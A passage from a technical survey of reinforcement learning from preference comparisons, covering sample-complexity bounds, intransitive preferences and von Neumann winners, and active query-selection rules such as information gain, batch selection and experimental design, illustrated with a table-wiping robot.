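The total number of samples grows as $dR^7/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features in a linear model of the preferences and $R$ is the reward range. This was the first bound for such methods to grow polynomially with $R$. It settled an open question by showing that exponential growth, which earlier researchers had suspected was unavoidable, can be avoided. But at a range of 10, $R^7$ is 10 million, while $e^R$ is only about 22,000, and $R^7$ stays larger until the range reaches about 22. Compared with the $\kappa^2$ in Wang and colleagues' bound, $R^7$ is already smaller at a range of 7.

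In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter language model and a program as the judge, the full method's answers won 73.3% of comparisons on new prompts after three rounds, only slightly more than the 72.4% for a standard method that drew both answers from the current model. The fault was clearer in a separate test, where one answer in each training pair always came from the original model. The trained model beat the original 89% of the time, but its rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds, because further wins against a weak opponent taught it almost nothing.

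The proof covers only a single choice of a whole answer. Chen and colleagues leave its extension to several steps open, so it may not apply to a robot, which acts over many steps. Wu and Sun's algorithm handles many steps and compares each round's policy with the previous one, which should keep the comparisons close as training settles. Its bound still contains $\kappa$ because the analysis uses the smallest slope anywhere on the curve.

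### One verdict for the whole episode

Even a well-matched comparison doesn't show which steps decided it. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study this problem separately in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. The rater scores the whole episode, so the learner sees the sum of the rewards but not the reward for each step.

The learner can work out the reward for each step by counting how often each step occurs in an episode. Suppose three strokes and one wringing of the cloth earn 1.0 in total, and one stroke and two wringings also earn 1.0. Then a stroke is worth 0.2 and a wringing 0.4. With noisy scores and many kinds of step, the learner uses least squares to fit one reward to each state-action pair. It takes the counts from observed episodes, so mistakes in its model of the environment don't distort the reward estimates.

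The learner still has to explore, and keeping the computation easy takes more samples. If the environment is known, an optimistic learner has a regret of about $SAH\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ episodes, but choosing its policy is a hard optimisation problem. Efroni and colleagues therefore add random noise to the estimated rewards and plan as usual, as Wu and Sun later did for comparisons. In an unknown environment this gives a regret of about $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$. For 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound falls below the largest possible regret after 160,000 episodes and the second after 64 billion.

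A policy gradient algorithm can make every action in a high-scoring episode more likely, so it doesn't need to divide the score among the actions. Efroni and colleagues point out that the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with episode length when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would fix this.

*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) reduces the score to a single good-or-bad label at the end of each episode. It assumes that the labels follow a parametric model, a formula with a fixed set of unknown numbers. Its algorithm is computationally efficient, and the regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. One bit per episode is therefore enough in principle, provided the labels follow a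 simple enough model.

### When the total hides the steps

Such guarantees can fail with even a small departure from linear rewards. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* constructs problems with only two steps and known transitions, where the reward at each step is a curved function of a weighted sum of $d$ features. A learner that sees both rewards needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, while one that sees only their total needs exponentially many in $d$, even to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

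The proof shows that the second learner faces a problem already known to be hard, the ReLU bandit, in which an action earns nothing unless it points close enough to an unknown direction. A simple case illustrates how two informative rewards can add up to an uninformative total. Let the action $a$ be a direction in $d$-dimensional space, let $\theta$ be the unknown direction, and let $x = a \cdot \theta$ measure how well they agree. The first step earns $x$, and the second earns $-x$ or $-\tfrac12$, whichever is larger. (Adding a constant to each would keep them positive.) The total is

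$$x + \max(-x, -\tfrac12) = \max(0,\, x - \tfrac12)$$

which is zero unless $a$ lies within 60 degrees of $\theta$. In 50 dimensions, about one random direction in 11,000 does. In 100 dimensions, it is about one in 20 million. A learner that could see the first reward would need only $d$ different directions to work out $\theta$, apart from noise. Comparisons don't help either, because comparing two episodes can't reveal more than their two totals would.

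Learning becomes efficient again when policies can reach only a limited variety of states and actions. The paper measures this variety by the coverability $C$, the smallest number for which, at each step, some fixed distribution gives every state-action pair at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy gives it. In a finite problem, $C$ is at most $SA$, because the uniform distribution achieves that. In the example with directions, $C$ is enormous because different policies can try many unrelated directions. About $CdH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough, whatever the shape of the reward function, where $d$ now measures the size of the set of functions the learner considers. The same rate holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, apart from a constant that depends on how decisive the rater is.

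The algorithm has to choose its reward model and value estimates together, picking the pair that predicts the highest return among those that fit the data. If it fits the reward model first and then explores, a wrong model can keep it in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model, however many episodes it runs. The algorithm is simpler when actions have predictable results, because the value estimates alone then determine the predicted total reward of each trajectory.

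Learning from one score per trajectory can be difficult even without exploration. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. With one score per trajectory, the learner needs on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories in the worst case. The paper gives an algorithm that achieves this rate when the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour well. For learners that see the reward at every step, the known lower bound is $H^3/\epsilon^2$.

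Their hard case for the $H^4$ bound is simple. The agent moves along a chain with one state per step and picks one of two actions each time. It has nothing to learn about the environment, and the recordings contain plenty of both actions. But the noise in a total can be as large as $H$, so after $n$ trajectories the learner knows the difference between the two actions at any one step only to within about $H/\sqrt n$. Over $H$ steps, the losses can add up to $H^2/\sqrt n$. Bringing that below $\epsilon$ takes $H^4/\epsilon^2$ trajectories. For preferences, Ren and Xie prove an upper bound with the same leading term, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model over the whole range of totals, so saturation can still increase the number of labels.

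An extra factor of $H$ is tolerable for short episodes, but learning can take far more trajectories if "good" means that every step went right, the standard many people would use to judge whether a robot had loaded a dishwasher. Suppose each of $H$ steps has one right action and one wrong one, and the recorded behaviour picks between them at random. Only one trajectory in $2^H$ is labelled "good", and all the others get the same "bad" label, however many mistakes they contain. Ren and Xie prove that getting the average shortfall in success probability below 1/8 can take at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 268 million for 30. Labels on the individual steps would reveal the right actions after a single trajectory, because if one action is marked wrong, the other must be right.

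Many ways of combining steps lie between the sum and the all-or-nothing verdict, and Ren and Xie use two coefficients to identify which are learnable. The first measures how far two reward functions can differ step by step while producing nearly the same verdicts on the recorded trajectories. It is exponentially large for the all-or-nothing verdict. The second measures how much of a difference in rewards disappears when the learner plans backwards one step at a time. If both coefficients are moderate, and the rule for combining steps is known and suits backward planning, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially with $H$.

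### Beyond a short list of features

A designer who uses a linear reward has to know the right features. Kernel methods replace the features with a measure of similarity between situations, so two nearby strokes at the edge of the table have similar rewards. This amounts to a linear model with infinitely many features, with the later ones mattering less and less. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove that one comparison per episode is enough to learn in this setting if the same similarity measure describes how the environment responds.

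Their algorithm fits the reward by logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the estimate simple. Like Wu and Sun's algorithm, it explores by adding random noise to its value estimates. Its running time is polynomial in the number of episodes.

The price of this flexibility depends on how smooth the functions are. For the Matérn family of kernels, with smoothness $\nu$ and $d$ numbers describing each state and action, let $\beta = 2\nu/d + 1$. The regret after $K$ episodes is then at most about

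$$K^{\,1 - \frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}$$

For very smooth functions, the exponent approaches one half, as in the linear case, where halving the average regret takes four times as many episodes. If $\nu$ is half of $d$, the exponent is 11/12, and halving the average regret takes 4,096 times as many episodes and labels. Pavlovic and colleagues' result shows that learning is possible, but it guarantees only very slow progress for rough rewards. Their bound still contains the exponential constant $\kappa$.

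A reward that scores each step separately can't capture some goals. For example, a rater may accept wiping the floor or the table with a cloth, but never wiping the floor and then the table with the same cloth. The reward then depends on the whole trajectory. Learning such a reward from comparisons is no harder in principle, since the labels already apply to whole trajectories, and Wu and Sun's posterior sampling algorithm can do so without modification.

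The difficulty is planning. Dynamic programming works backwards and finds one best action for each state, but here the best action in a state depends on how the robot got there. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there can be $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ different histories before the last action. Wu and Sun write that it is unclear how to solve this planning problem efficiently even when states and actions are finite, so the robot could have an exact model of what the rater wants and still be unable to compute what to do. A designer can sometimes avoid this by adding a little memory to the state, such as whether the cloth has touched the floor, but must know in advance which parts of the history matter.

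### Preferences that go in circles

Everything so far assumes that some reward, however complicated, explains the answers. Even the three wiping policies that beat each other in a circle fit this assumption, because each wipe had a fixed value. But a rater's preferences between individual trajectories can also be circular, and then no reward fits them. Wang and colleagues cite experiments that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969, in which people's choices were circular, or intransitive.

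Suppose the robot can reproduce three wipes, A, B and C, exactly. The rater prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. No reward can match all three preferences, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, for B than for C, and for C than for A. The Bradley–Terry model will still fit scores to these answers. If the rater compares each pair equally often, the scores follow the overall win rates, so A comes first, C second and B last. A robot trained on these scores would always perform A, although the rater prefers C to A 70% of the time.

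The von Neumann winner, which replaces the best policy in such cases, maximises its win rate against its worst opponent:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \Pr(\tau \succ \tau'), \qquad \tau \sim \pi,\ \tau' \sim \pi'$$

In the example, it performs A one time in seven, B two times in seven, and C four times in seven. Against A, it wins with probability

$$\tfrac17 \cdot 0.5 + \tfrac27 \cdot 0.1 + \tfrac47 \cdot 0.7 = 0.5$$

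and the same sum for B and for C also gives one half. Such a policy always exists, and social choice theorists have studied the idea since the 1960s as a way of turning votes into a lottery over the candidates.

To find it, Wang and colleagues run two learners, each in its own copy of the environment. After every episode the rater compares the two results, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0. Each learner's rewards change as the other improves, so both use algorithms designed for rewards that an adversary may change arbitrarily. In a finite problem where only the final state matters, such as how clean the kitchen is at the end, this takes about $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ comparisons. The bound doesn't depend on $\kappa$ because the goal is a win rate, which doesn't have to be converted into a reward. But every episode needs a label, so the number of labels grows with the complexity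 of the environment. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4 billion labels.

With linear features instead of a finite list of states, the bound is $d^7H^{14}/\epsilon^7$, which is too large to be practical even for three features and ten steps. If the preference can depend on the whole trajectory, the bound again grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, but the algorithm is a variant of the one behind P-OMLE and requires the same kind of search over all plausible models. Whether an ordinary single-agent algorithm could find the von Neumann winner is an open question.

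Aiming for a von Neumann winner also has drawbacks. The winner may have to act at random, so the robot could wipe the table differently from one day to the next. When a reward exists, the winner is sure to maximise it only if actions have predictable results. Of Xu and colleagues' two policies, the one that always earns 0.01 is the von Neumann winner, although its average reward is a tenth of the other's.

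## How can a learner decide which trajectories to ask about?

A table-wiping robot's 1,000 recorded wipes form 499,500 pairs, and a rater who labels 750 pairs an hour would need 666 hours to compare them all. The learner would gain little from most of her answers, because it could have predicted them or because the two wipes look too similar to judge. A selection rule picks the few pairs for the rater to see. The threshold rules of Wu and Sun and of Sekhari and colleagues determine whether to request a label for a given pair, while the rules in this section rank many candidate pairs.

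An ideal rule would plan the whole series of questions in advance, allowing for every possible answer. That problem is NP-hard, so practical rules are greedy. They score each trajectory by how useful an answer about it alone would be, and the learner asks about the one with the highest score.

### Uncertainty about the answer

Uniform sampling gives every pair the same chance. It takes no computation, and researchers use it as the baseline for everything else.

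Predictive entropy favours pairs whose answer the learner can't predict. If the reward model gives a probability $p$ that the rater prefers the first clip, the score is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A learner can ask about the clips whose predicted answers have the highest entropy, which is 1 bit when the reward model gives a positive answer a 50% probability and 0.08 bits at 99%. This requires only one reward model, so the only added computation is scoring the candidate clips.

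Ensemble disagreement, the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, needs several separately trained reward models. If model $k$ of $K$ predicts $p_k$, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the score is the variance:

$$\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K (p_k - \bar p)^2$$

Training and scoring take $K$ times as much computation as with a single model. In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues limit the computation for both rules by scoring only a random sample of the possible pairs.

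The learner's prediction of a rater's answer can have high entropy for two reasons. The learner may not know what the rater wants, or it may know that she likes both clips equally and could choose either. Her answer is useful only in the first case, and the learner can't distinguish the two cases from entropy alone.

### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed a rule called volume removal. The reward has unknown weights $\omega$, and the learner keeps a probability distribution over them. After an answer $q$ to a query $Q$, it multiplies the probability of each $\omega$ by $P(q \mid Q, \omega)$, the chance that a rater with those weights would answer $q$. The total then falls from 1 to $\bar p(q)$, the average chance of that answer. This fall is the volume that the answer removes, and the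 rule picks the query with the largest expected fall:

$$\sum_q \bar p(q)\,\big(1-\bar p(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_q \bar p(q)^2$$

For a pair of trajectories this equals $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is largest when $\bar p$ is one half. Volume removal therefore ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of the average prediction and has the same weakness.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal query under volume removal, because nobody can predict which copy the rater will pick. They explain that the rule works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck at some other, more useful pair. In another of their examples, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would ask the rater to compare 4.9 with 5.1, which splits the possibilities in half, but the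 rater could not see the difference.

Their alternative is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward. If $p_\omega$ is the prediction under weights $\omega$, the gain is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(p_\omega)\big]$$

The term $H(\bar p)$ is the learner's uncertainty about the rater's answer. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known, so it comes from the rater's inconsistency.

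Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, one that favours speed and one that punishes streaks. If the two wipes are nearly identical, both functions predict 50%. The entropy is 1 bit, but the rater's wavering accounts for all of it, and the gain is zero. If one wipe is fast and streaky and the other slow and clean, one function predicts 90% and the other 10%. The average is still 50% and the entropy is still 1 bit, but a learner that knew the right function would be left with only 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The gain is therefore 0.53 bits. The table adds two more pairs:

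| Predictions under the two reward functions | Entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 70% and 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 99% and 59% | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Disagreement avoids entropy's worst mistake because it gives identical clips a score of zero. But it gives a pair of clips with predictions of 70% and 30% the same score as a pair with predictions of 99% and 59%, although the second pair is nearly twice as informative. Entropy and volume removal do worse, ranking the less informative pair higher.

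In practice, the learner draws $M$ plausible reward functions and replaces both averages in the formula with averages over these samples. Volume removal needs the same samples, so the two rules take about the same amount of computation. If the set of queries is finite and there are no sampling errors, 30 questions chosen greedily by information gain are guaranteed to be at least 95% as informative as the best 10, by the formula in *Asking Easy Questions*.

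Under the same paper's stopping rule, the designer assigns each question a cost in bits, and the learner stops when no question's gain exceeds its cost. At a cost of 0.15 bits, the learner would ask the question with predictions of 99% and 59%, but not the one with 70% and 30%. Setting the cost is hard because the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the rater's time is worth.

### Drawing plausible reward functions

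When the reward has a few known features, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) samples its weights with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more time at more plausible weights. The learner has to run the algorithm again after every answer, while the rater waits.

A neural network has too many weights for this. Even a bell-shaped distribution over 5,000 weights needs a table of 25 million variances and covariances. Common substitutes are a small ensemble of networks, or dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it.

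In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep the bell-shaped distribution but restrict it to 200 directions in the space of weights, which shrinks the table to 40,000 entries. They find the directions by training the network on a few initial labels and recording how its weights move. Random directions also work if there are enough of them. An extended Kalman filter then updates the distribution after each answer. With 60 queries, this took about a fifth as long as an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble has to retrain on all the labels after every answer, while the filter uses only the newest one.

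Once the learner has sampled its reward functions, scoring a large pool of trajectories takes fairly little compute. Each function scores each trajectory once, and the learner then compares two trajectories by subtracting their scores. For 1,000 wipes and 100 sampled functions, the learner computes 100,000 scores and then does simple arithmetic on the 499,500 pairs.

### Asking about the best behaviour

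The rules so far are designed to learn the whole reward function, including parts the robot doesn't need. For example, it doesn't need to know how much worse a flooded table is than a soaked one if it will never cause either. *APReL*, a software library of selection rules by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), includes several for finding the best trajectory instead. One of them picks two plausible reward functions for which acting on the wrong one would lose a lot of reward, and shows the rater the best trajectory under each.

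Duelling Thompson sampling leaves the choice to chance. The simplest version draws two reward functions at random from the posterior and compares the best trajectory under each:

$$\tau^i = \arg\max_\tau R_{\omega_i}(\tau), \qquad \omega_1, \omega_2 \sim p(\omega \mid \text{labels})$$

The learner can ask about each trajectory with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, so it soon stops asking about hopeless behaviour. Agnihotri and colleagues' algorithm does this with policies instead of single trajectories. Each draw takes only one pass through the list if the learner picks from a list of recordings, but if it has to find the best policy for each draw, every query requires a full round of planning or training.

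As the learner becomes surer of the reward, the two draws pick the same trajectory more and more often, and comparing a trajectory with itself is useless. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, draw only one candidate this way and choose its rival separately. A "sparring" rival is usually another strong candidate, drawn with a probability proportional to $e^{s_i/T}$, where $s_i$ is the candidate's predicted win score and a lower temperature $T$ favours the strongest. A "maximum variance" rival is the one for which the learner is least sure of the chance of winning:

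$$\arg\max_i \; \mathrm{Var}\big[P(\tau_{\text{best}} \succ \tau_i)\big]$$

One method puts both scores on a common scale and averages them with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. On a standard two-variable test function, it needed the fewest queries when the weights were equal.

Cercola and colleagues estimate the variance with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best weights using the curvature of the loss. They apply it only to the last layer of the reward model. For their language model, that layer has about 512 weights, so the table of second derivatives has about 262,000 entries, compared with about 5 quadrillion for all 70 million weights. This restriction makes the computation feasible, but the variance estimate leaves out any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

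### Choosing a batch

A learner that picks queries one at a time has to update its model and search again before each one. Choosing queries in batches reduces the waiting and lets several raters answer at once, but the learner has to choose every query in a batch without knowing the answers to the others.

Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs tends to produce ten versions of one question. In the earlier example, comparing the fast, streaky wipe with the slow, clean one gives 0.53 bits of information. Asking the same question again adds 0.21 bits if the rater's errors are independent, and nothing if she just repeats her first answer. The learner also can't find the best batch by checking every one, because there are $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 queries from 1,000, and each batch has 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

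*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) therefore proposed some shortcuts. They start with a shortlist of high-scoring queries and then thin it out:

- The medoid method sorts the shortlist into as many clusters as the batch has places and takes the most central query of each cluster.
- The boundary medoid method does the same with only the queries on the outer edge of the shortlist, which spreads the batch out further. Finding this edge can be slow.
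- Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the one with the lower score, until the batch is the right size.

Biyik and colleagues later replaced these with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over batches that balances score and variety. In the standard form, query $i$ has a score $g_i$, two queries have a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of a batch $S$ is proportional to the determinant of the matrix with entries $g_i s_{ij} g_j$. For two queries this is

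$$g_1^2\, g_2^2\, (1 - s_{12}^2)$$

A batch of two queries, each with a score of 1, gets a value of 0.10 if their similarity is 0.95. Replacing one of them with a query that has a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the value to 0.49, so the learner favors the lower-scoring but less similar query. It searches only approximately for the batch with the highest probability, because an exact search would again take too long.

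Coverage sampling considers only variety. Lee and colleagues treat each pair of clips as a point $x$ by stringing together all the states in both, and choose a set $S$ of $n$ points that solves

$$\min_{|S| = n} \; \max_x \; \min_{c \in S} \lVert x - c \rVert$$

so that no candidate is far from a chosen query. They use a greedy approximation. For two 50-step clips, each point contains 100 states, and the distance calculations slowed down query selection noticeably in their experiments. The distance also depends on the order of the clips, so swapping them makes the same question look like a different one. Coverage takes no account of what the learner already knows. Lee and colleagues also tried a hybrid rule, which shortlists queries by entropy or disagreement and then spreads the batch out.

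### Experimental design with random exploration

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before reinforcement learning: which experiments will determine a set of unknown numbers most precisely? Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply their answer to trajectories. They assume a linear reward with known features, and describe each pair by the difference between the features of its trajectories, $x = \phi(\tau) - \phi(\tau')$. The matrix

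$$V = \lambda I + \sum x x^\top$$

adds up the pairs that the rater has compared so far, where $\lambda$ is a constant and $I$ the identity matrix. A larger determinant means that fewer reward weights remain plausible. D-optimal design chooses the queries that make the determinant as large as possible.

Asking about a pair multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1 + x^\top V^{-1} x$. Suppose the robot has two features, water left and time taken, and $V$ starts as the identity matrix. A pair of wipes that differ only in water, by 2, would multiply the determinant by 5, and a pair that differ only in time, by 1, would multiply it by 2, so the learner asks about water first. Asking about water again would multiply the determinant by only 1.8, so the next question is about time. The rule therefore avoids redundant questions without a separate measure of similarity. Because the formula doesn't contain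 the answers, the learner can also choose a whole batch before the rater sees any of it.

The formula also ignores how predictable an answer is. A flooded table and a clean one have very different amounts of water, so this pair would score highly even though the rater's choice is obvious. Weighting each pair by the slope of the logistic curve would correct this. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the unweighted matrix because updating it takes little computation, and point out that regret bounds with the weighted version have the same factor of $\sqrt\kappa$.

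Experimental design can only choose from the pairs it has, so the algorithm also has to produce useful trajectories. It does this by random exploration:

1. At the start of a batch, the learner fits the reward weights to all the labels so far and trains a reference policy on this estimate.
2. In each round, it adds random noise to the estimate, as Wu and Sun's algorithm does, and trains a policy on the noisy reward. It then records one trajectory from this policy and one from the reference policy, but doesn't ask for a label yet.
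3. It keeps track of what the determinant would be if the rater compared every recorded pair. Once the determinant has grown by a set factor, such as 2, it stops recording.
4. It picks queries from the recorded pairs one at a time, always the one that raises the determinant most, and it may pick the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given.
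5. The raters answer the chosen queries in parallel, and the next batch begins.

With $d$ features and $T$ rounds, the regret is at most about $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$, ignoring logarithms. Collecting labels in batches increases this bound by only a constant factor, and the number of batches grows with the logarithm of $T$. For example, with ten features, trajectory features of length at most 1, and a growth factor of 2, there are at most about 170 batches in a million rounds. Unlike Wu and Sun's main guarantee, this regret bound holds in any environment where some standard algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for a given reward.

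If only the final policy matters, the designer can use a simpler version without batches, which adds the noise to zero instead of to the estimate. The agent then behaves badly during training, but the final policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best after about $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ labels. This bound is lower than the one for Zhan and colleagues' REGIME whenever $\kappa$ exceeds $d$. In the earlier example with ten features, it is higher, at 500,000 labels compared with 250,000 for REGIME. The algorithm also avoids REGIME's search for the best pair of policies.

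None of these theorems guarantees that experimental design reduces the number of labels needed. Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound rules out such a guarantee for regret this low, so experimental design can save labels only on problems that are easier than the worst case.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on one such problem, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A scripted teacher compared trajectories of 150 steps. Training lasted 30 rounds, with five pairs of trajectories per round, so even the version that labelled every pair used only 150 labels. All versions did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, which received 4.9 million reward values. The version with experimental design scored highest and used clearly fewer labels than the others. The result is encouraging, but the task is easy and its reward is linear. The researchers also set the amount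 of noise with their own simple formula instead of the theorem's. Computation would be more of a problem on a harder task, because the algorithm trains a new policy in every round, even when it requests no labels.

### Why the learner shows only what it has done

All the rules above choose among trajectories that already exist, rather than making up the pair whose comparison would be most informative. In most of the theory, the learner doesn't know how the environment responds to its actions, so a trajectory it made up might be impossible. It might show the cloth passing through a cup, for example, and the rater's opinion of that wouldn't help a real robot. Even in a known environment, chance affects what happens, so the learner can choose a policy but not the exact trajectory that results. Most of the theorems also count interactions with the environment, and a learner that could inspect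 any trajectory without interacting with it would skip the exploration they are meant to measure.

Choosing the most informative policy is also hard. The possible average features of policies form a convex shape, which can have an enormous number of corners. A policy's uncertainty score is its distance from a reference policy, measured by $V^{-1}$, and the greatest distance is always at some corner. But a corner can be farther than all its neighbours without being the farthest overall, so a step-by-step search may stop too early. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that maximising such a score is intractable even in finite problems with known transitions. Adding noise to the reward avoids this search.

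### Constructing a query

A learner that knows the dynamics can construct its queries. In Sadigh and colleagues' work on simulated driving, the learner searches for the starting state and two action sequences whose comparison has the highest score, and uses the dynamics to turn these into physically possible trajectories. The search takes time, and Biyik and colleagues report that participants in a later study complained about the speed of a similar system. Choosing from a pool of ready-made trajectories is faster, but the pool may not contain the trajectories that would make the best query.

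If the dynamics are unknown, the learner can fit a dynamics model to its recordings. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses such a model to construct imaginary trajectories, including ones on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. A person then labels these trajectories with rewards. This lets the learner ask about a dangerous manoeuvre without performing it, but if the dynamics model is wrong, the learner may ask about things that can't happen.

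Nadagouda and colleagues replace most of the search with a formula. In their model of the rater, described earlier, the options are points in space, and the noise grows with their distance from her ideal point $w$. She prefers $p$ to $q$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\lVert w-q\rVert^4 + \lVert w-p\rVert^4}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the link function and $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise. The learner's belief about $w$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$. Their method, Info-Synth, works out the most informative pair in three steps:

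1. The answer should be as unpredictable as possible for the learner, so the midpoint of the two options goes at $\mu$.
2. The answer should be as clear as possible for the rater, so the options lie on a line through $\mu$ in the direction $v$ in which the learner is least certain.
3. A search over a single number finds the best distance $r$ from the midpoint, which gives the options $\mu + rv$ and $\mu - rv$.

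Suppose the rater's ideal lies one unit from $\mu$ along this line. With a logistic link and $\sigma_0 = 1$, she picks the closer option 57% of the time when the options are 0.1 units from the midpoint, 73% when they are 1 unit away, and 57% when they are 10 units away. If the noise didn't grow with distance, her answers would become more reliable as the options moved further apart, and the learner would choose the pair with the greatest separation. How well information gain selects queries therefore depends on how accurate the model of the rater is.

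Constructing a query also takes much less computation than checking every pair. For 500 items in ten dimensions, checking all 124,750 pairs takes about 12,000 times as many operations, according to the paper's formulas for computation.

If the rater can judge only existing items, the learner must replace the constructed pair with a real one. Picking the item nearest to each option in the constructed pair can change the direction or length of the comparison and lose much of its value. Nadagouda and colleagues instead estimate how much information each real pair would lose, using the curvature of the information gain around its maximum. They shortlist the pairs that would lose least and compute the exact gain only for those. On artificial data with 100 items in ten dimensions, this worked as well as checking every pair and was faster. With many dimensions, the curvature itself takes a lot of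 computation, so they instead shortlist pairs whose midpoint and direction are close to those of the constructed pair.

The method suits tasks where the designer can produce whatever each point represents. In one experiment, the points were settings of a simulated robot's steering controller, and the robot could drive with any of them. This isn't guaranteed for a table-wiping robot. The ideal comparison might include a wipe that leaves no water and takes one second, but there may be no sequence of actions that produces it.

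## Does choosing queries save labels in practice?

A fair way to test a selection rule is to train the same learner twice with the same number of labels, once on chosen queries and once on random ones. When the learner uses a few hand-made features, chosen queries can work much better, as Wilson and colleagues found on mountain car. With neural networks, chosen queries have done better than random ones in some tests and worse in others.

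### Disagreement against random queries

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a scripted teacher to compare choosing queries by ensemble disagreement with choosing them at random. They used 700 labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for most of the Atari games. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement produced a worse agent than choosing at random. They called the rule a crude approximation and hoped later work would estimate the value of each answer directly.

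The timing of the queries had a clearer effect. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly.

Lee and colleagues compared more rules in 2021, on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. They trained PEBBLE ten times with each rule, using 2,000 labels from a scripted teacher. Both uncertainty rules, entropy and disagreement, beat random queries. Coverage sampling did no better than random, and the hybrid rules did worse than uncertainty alone. Coverage sampling is meant to avoid near-duplicate queries in a batch, so near-duplicates were probably not what limited learning on this task.

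One of the scripted teachers called two clips equal if their rewards were close. The uncertainty rules selected more of these ties than the other rules did, and still produced the best walkers. Ties can be informative because an "equal" label shows that two clips have similar total rewards when the learner's estimates of them were uncertain. A rater who had to pick one of the clips would answer at random instead.

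Lee and colleagues also tried doubling or halving the number of queries in the first session while keeping the total the same. This made little difference in most of their environments. Queries apparently need to continue during training, but the exact schedule matters less.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

Learners such as PEBBLE pick their queries from stored old recordings. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this is why clever selection often barely beats random selection. The clips that look most informative for the reward model often show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. For example, a table robot's rater might have to compare two ways of dropping the cloth when the robot is now learning to reach the corners. Her answer improves the reward model only for situations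 the robot no longer gets into.

They demonstrated the problem on a task with eight labels, in which a point moves across a square towards a goal. Random selection and disagreement both tended to pick clips from places that the current policy didn't visit. Picking only recent clips made the agent learn much better. On three walking and running tasks, they also found that the current policy was unlikely to take the actions in PEBBLE's chosen clips.

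A short bound explains why recent clips should be enough. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let $\alpha$ be the average error in estimating long-term value from that reward. The learner's estimate of its own policy's value is then wrong by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

on average. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $100\epsilon + \alpha$. Errors about behaviour that the policy never shows don't appear in it.

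However, the bound only covers how accurately the learner evaluates its current policy. Improving the policy also requires estimating whether actions it hasn't taken recently would be better. Hu and colleagues tested whether including older behavior would help by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from all the stored recordings, and performance fell. Their agent still explores because soft actor-critic rewards randomness in its actions, and removing that reward hurt performance.

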